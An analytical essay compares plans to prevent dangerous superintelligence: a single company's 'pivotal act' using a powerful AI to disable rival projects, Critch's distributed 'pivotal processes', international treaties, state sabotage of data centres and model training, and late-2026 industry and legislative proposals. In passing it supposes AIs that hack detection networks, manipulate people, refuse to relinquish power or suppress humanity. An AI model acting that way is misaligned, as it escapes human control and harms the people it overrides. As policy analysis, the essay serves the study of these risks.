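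Gain-of-function research has far fewer commercial backers than AI, so a world that couldn't ban it would probably struggle to restrain AI. Still, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but was writing only for himself, points out that governments already outlaw some kinds of dangerous research, including work on chemical and biological weapons. But he adds that the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years despite an international convention against it.

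One defender of pivotal acts distinguishes two meanings of "safer". A careful company that rules out a pivotal act is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but a disaster may be no less likely overall, because a careless company could still cause one later. The defender compares this to American regulators blocking early COVID tests, which prevented any harm from faulty tests but did much more harm by limiting testing.

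This defender also wants people to discuss pivotal acts openly, because a group that had thought about one for years would make fewer mistakes than a group that improvised. Scholars can discuss pivotal acts without intending to carry one out. An AI company would find this harder, because its rivals can't easily tell an academic exercise from a real plan.

### From an act to a process

Critch doesn't think humanity should give up on large changes. His second essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022), published two months later, separates the outcome from the way people reach it. His example of an outcome is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of electromagnetic pulse devices shuts down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI.

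If one institution imposed this on the world, it would be a pivotal act. If several states and companies each did part of it, with one designing the devices and others installing them in their own territory, Critch would call it a pivotal process. He doesn't predict that a process will succeed, but he thinks it is safer because it changes the world piece by piece. He also thinks it is more practical, since nobody has to staff a laboratory with people willing to violate borders and property rights.

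Yudkowsky replied that Critch's proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to a country that refused. He said he had chosen a blunt example, destroying the world's AI chips, to make it obvious how frightening such acts are.

The pulse network looks alarming once someone fills in the details. If it monitored 100 million machines and wrongly flagged one in a million each day, it would destroy 100 harmless machines a day, some of them perhaps in hospitals. One commenter asked what a network based in the United States would do about a suspected rogue AI in China. Another argued that any system able to recognise a rogue AI would have to be complicated, so a clever AI could probably hack it.

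These are good objections to the immune system, but a company that built the same network alone would face all of them and would also lack anyone's consent. In a process, a country can refuse the devices or test a few before buying more. However, even one country that refuses can leave a gap that an AI could use.

### Would a government let a company do it?

A company planning a pivotal act would also have to keep its own government from intervening. One commenter on Critch's first essay was surprised that so few people raised this, and argued that as soon as a company revealed that it had a sufficiently powerful AI, the nearest state would seize it.

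The company could try to act in secret, but designing a machine is usually a small part of the work. It would also have to order parts, build a factory and hire technicians, who might tell others about their jobs. Competitors would try to recruit its engineers. If it made threats instead, the police might arrive with a search warrant before it could carry them out.

A pure software attack would be faster and easier to hide, but it would have to reach nearly every rival. The commenter compares it with Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges. Stuxnet's makers apparently had the resources of one or more governments and knew exactly which machines to target, but by the commenter's estimate they destroyed about 10% of the centrifuges. An attack on all advanced AI would have to work against many kinds of computer, including some with no internet connection, and against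 spare chips in warehouses.

Foreign governments might intervene too. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) considers an American government project to build superintelligence in a desert compound. Satellites could easily observe the compound, and the paper predicts that China wouldn't wait quietly for the project to succeed.

A much more capable AI might avoid these obstacles by acting within hours, before any state understood what was happening. But the company would then be relying on an AI whose actions nobody had time to check. A state that seized the AI might also use it for its own pivotal act instead of preventing one.

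### Would the effects last?

If an AI melted people's chips, they could make new ones. One campaigner who tries to inform the public about AI risk argues that the usual accounts of pivotal acts leave out the most important part, which is that the AI would have to suppress people forever to stop them from rebuilding, since they would resent a restriction that nobody had explained to them. An AI that could suppress all of humanity would have many ways to prevent a rival besides destroying chips.

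Even without new factories, the protection would fade as programmers found ways to do more with fewer chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. If this continued, a group with a fraction *f* of the computing power behind the most advanced AI could match that AI after

*t* = 8 × log₂(1 / *f*) months

A group with 10% of the computing power would need a little over two years, and a group with 1% would need about four and a half. An attack that destroyed 99% of the world's advanced chips might therefore cause a delay of less than five years if the owners of the remaining chips pooled them. These estimates are uncertain because each halving of the computing power needed could plausibly take 5 to 14 months. Progress would probably slow if researchers had fewer chips for experiments, but AI that does research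 could speed it up.

The campaigner proposes a different pivotal act, aimed at people instead of hardware. An aligned superintelligence would show the world how quickly it could become powerful, harm nobody, explain that the next such AI could kill everyone, and switch itself off. People could then decide for themselves whether to regulate AI.

This avoids permanent suppression but not the alignment problem. The developers would have to trust a superintelligence to tell the truth, avoid manipulating anyone and give up its power afterwards. They would also still have a copy of it, which somebody could steal or switch back on. And some governments might respond by racing to build their own, as they might after any proof that AI is powerful.

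Another writer argues that even permanently ending rival projects might not give the winners much time. In this scenario, a limited AI uploads a group of people with enhanced intelligence and removes every outside threat. The group plan to keep improving their own minds, then take as long as they need to decide what goals to give a superintelligence.

The newest members then discover that the latest enhancement has changed their values. The others could find out at any moment and vote to exclude them, so the newest members want to launch the superintelligence while they still have influence. Because they are also the cleverest people alive, they may well persuade everyone else.

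Launching the AI could be disastrous even if it pursued exactly the goals its developers gave it, because those goals might have a flaw that nobody had noticed. People who are good at giving an AI a goal aren't necessarily good at judging whether the goal is wise. The writer's example is a well-known proposal for combining the wishes of all humanity, which went years before anyone noticed that it would give extra influence to people who want to hurt others.

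The scenario depends on a long series of assumptions, but the same problem could arise through ordinary voting. Suppose the limited AI will allow a superintelligence once two-thirds of people agree on the superintelligence's goals. A majority that has 70% support today and loses a percentage point every year has a strong reason to act within three years, before its support falls below the threshold. Yudkowsky counted uploading researchers as a pivotal act because it would give them practically unlimited time, but they would have that time only if none of them gained by hurrying.

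### Treaties and pauses

A treaty that greatly improved humanity's prospects would be a pivotal process in Critch's terms, because it has no single actor. It could also be a pivotal act under Yudkowsky's definition, which depends on how much an action improves those prospects and not on how many people take part.

Whether a treaty helps enough depends on what people do with the time it gives them. Yudkowsky and Soares want to use it to make human researchers more intelligent, so that they can solve alignment. Carlsmith thinks this would probably take more than a decade if it relied on changing biological brains. He hopes instead that AIs can do much of the alignment research, which might take only a few years. A five-year treaty could be pivotal if Carlsmith's plan worked, but it could just postpone the danger if the only workable plan was to make researchers more intelligent.

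Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July 2026 plan by Kokotajlo and his colleague Larsen for a deal among all the major powers. They want the development of superintelligence to take many years, perhaps a decade, instead of one year.

Carlsmith disputes the common assumption that such a deal would collapse because each country does better by racing, whatever the others do. In his example, a country thinks extinction is 50% likely if it builds superintelligence first, 60% likely if its rival does, and 10% likely if neither rushes.

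Putting values on the outcomes shows how the incentives could work. Suppose the country values a world under its own leadership at 100, one under its rival's at 20, a shared one at 60 and extinction at zero. If both rush, each is equally likely to be first. These values are only an illustration, and not Carlsmith's own. The table gives the country's expected result:

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
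|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 54 | 8 |
| Country rushes | 50 | 29 |

The country does best by holding back if its rival does, and by rushing if its rival rushes. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part. Trust can be enough to sustain cooperation, but a country that assumes its rival will cheat may cause the race it fears. If the country valued its rival's leadership at zero and a shared world at 50, however, holding back would be worth only 45 and it would rush anyway. A government that doesn't believe in the danger would also rush.

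Even governments that wanted to cooperate would have trouble checking on each other. Advanced chips come from a few companies and usually sit in large data centres, so inspectors can count them. Research into better algorithms is much easier to hide. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could still be reasonably confident of preventing a catastrophic AI for a few years, by controlling chips and tightening the limits as algorithms improved. He doubts this could last for decades, and thinks the surveillance needed to find every secret project would itself be frightening.

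Deciding when to resume could be just as hard. Within one country, a regulator can examine a company's confidential plans without passing them to competitors. An international regulator might employ Chinese and American inspectors, and each government would fear that the other's inspectors would steal its secrets. The countries could share everything, but the leading country would then lose its lead. They could instead put a single body in charge of all advanced AI, but that might give the body a dangerous amount of power.

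Delay could also do harm, because safe superintelligence might prevent deaths and other catastrophes. Carlsmith estimates that an extra year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on whether one counts the risk to civilisation or the deaths of people alive now. He expects each of the first few years to lower the risk by much more than that, but the tenth might not.

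### Mutual sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues don't trust voluntary treaties. They think armed forces will want the abilities that a pause is supposed to prevent, and that each side will suspect the other of continuing in secret. They expect fear to restrain states instead, and call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that if one state tried to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They would start with spying, then move to secret interference, such as corrupting a model during training. If that failed, they could openly hack the data centre or its power supply, and as a last resort bomb it. The paper holds that this situation already exists because data centres are so hard to protect. A state doesn't need a powerful AI of its own to sabotage a rival's,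 and it may have the same reason to act whether the rival controls its AI or is about to lose control of it.

Sabotage would resemble the attacks that Critch warns against, except that states would carry it out, and every state would know in advance which projects the others would attack. Under the proposal, governments would make those limits clear, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial service by mistake. AI inspectors might help, because they could report whether a project was following the rules without revealing its secrets. That could also reduce the mistrust that makes international regulation difficult.

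The standoff is meant to give states time and a reason to agree on ways of checking each other's work, not to last for decades. Carlsmith thinks it could be dangerously unstable, partly because a country might learn to defend its data centres. Sabotage also requires good information, because a state won't deter a secret project it overlooks and might start a war if it misreads a harmless one.

### Proposals in late 2026

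By late 2026, the heads of leading AI companies were publicly asking for limits on their own industry. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposed that governments model AI regulation on the rules for aircraft, with technical tests for the most advanced models. In September, he called for companies to improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei 2026).

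In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation. The principles, as listed in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. Governments could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

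Anthropic has adopted a weaker version for itself. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment.

If each new generation of models took 120 days to build, and all work on the next one stopped during the wait, a 14-day wait would add about 12% to the time per generation, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would add 50% to 75%. The real delay would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the older model. These rules could slow a runaway process but wouldn't stop it.

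On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they want the leading companies to cap how far AI may surpass people. The companies could raise the cap as safety methods and human abilities improved. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding.

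Constantin (2026) adds in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would need safeguards in place before each increase. They would also need an agreed way to measure intelligence. A single score would be easy to compare, but two models with the same score might differ greatly in their ability to hack or make long-term plans.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the US Congress in September 2026, and it has not become law. Reason magazine reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligence and AI with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. It would bind companies under American law, so protecting anyone from a foreign project would require matching laws abroad.

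| Plan | Who acts | What it would stop | For how long | Needs a powerful AI first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal act by one company | The company and its AI | All rival projects | Until people rebuild, unless the AI keeps stopping them | Yes |
| Mutual sabotage | Rival states | Attempts to dominate through AI | Until states find a better arrangement | No |
| International restraint | A coalition, ideally with the US and China | Dangerous training, mainly through control of chips | A few years, perhaps longer | No |
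| Amodei's legislation | The US government | Very fast self-improvement and risky training | Perhaps 60 to 90 days per major model, or longer if the government blocks training | No |
| OpenAI's shared limits | The leading companies | AI too far above human ability | Until companies show adequate safeguards | No |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | The US government | Superintelligence and its listed precursors | As long as the law stands | No |

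Of these plans, only the pivotal act has to wait for a powerful AI. If at least one of the other plans would work, that is a problem for Yudkowsky's claim that people can't stop others without such an AI. Amodei's wait and OpenAI's cap would not be pivotal by themselves, because they leave companies free to keep building more capable AI. They could become part of a pivotal process if governments enforced them and researchers used the time well.

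Agreements between companies also raise a question of legitimacy. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts Amodei's warning about commercial pressure but asks whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei proposed slowing it down. A rule that keeps every company in its current position is convenient for whoever is ahead, even if the person who proposed it is sincere.

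A September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) asks the leading laboratories to negotiate a joint pacing framework that third parties can verify. The letter proposes this in addition to government action, because AI may advance faster than governments can respond. Outside verification would address part of Karpf's worry, since the companies would no longer judge their own compliance, but they would still write the rules.

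### What makes the step hard

A reader of Critch's first essay described a trade-off between technical and political ability, in which a plan with less of one needs more of the other. At the extremes, someone who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, and a ruler who already controlled the world would need no superintelligence. Real plans fall somewhere in between.

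Getting enough technical power is a serious obstacle for a company acting alone. It has no right to inspect its rivals or close their data centres, so it needs an AI that can overpower them, and it has to align that AI without a safe way to test it. Alignment is probably its hardest problem, because a mistake could be irreversible. But even a perfectly obedient AI wouldn't make the act legitimate. People who had never agreed to it would keep trying to undo it, and the company would have to keep stopping them.

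Governments already have most of the technical power they need. They can inspect data centres, cut off their electricity and restrict the supply of chips. Their main difficulties are agreeing to use these powers and enforcing the agreement against secret research. They also need some legitimacy, since a treaty imposed by two powers on everyone else would give other countries a reason to cheat.

AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* mocks people who think they might build a machine that turns the world into a paradise, yet consider it delusional to try to coordinate large numbers of people. This is a little unfair, because one talented team might be enough to build the machine, whereas a treaty needs every capable country to comply. But a violation isn't necessarily fatal, since inspectors might discover it while the project was still too weak to take over, and other countries could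 respond with sanctions or sabotage. By contrast, if a superintelligence misunderstood its instructions while disabling every rival project, there might be nobody left who could stop it.
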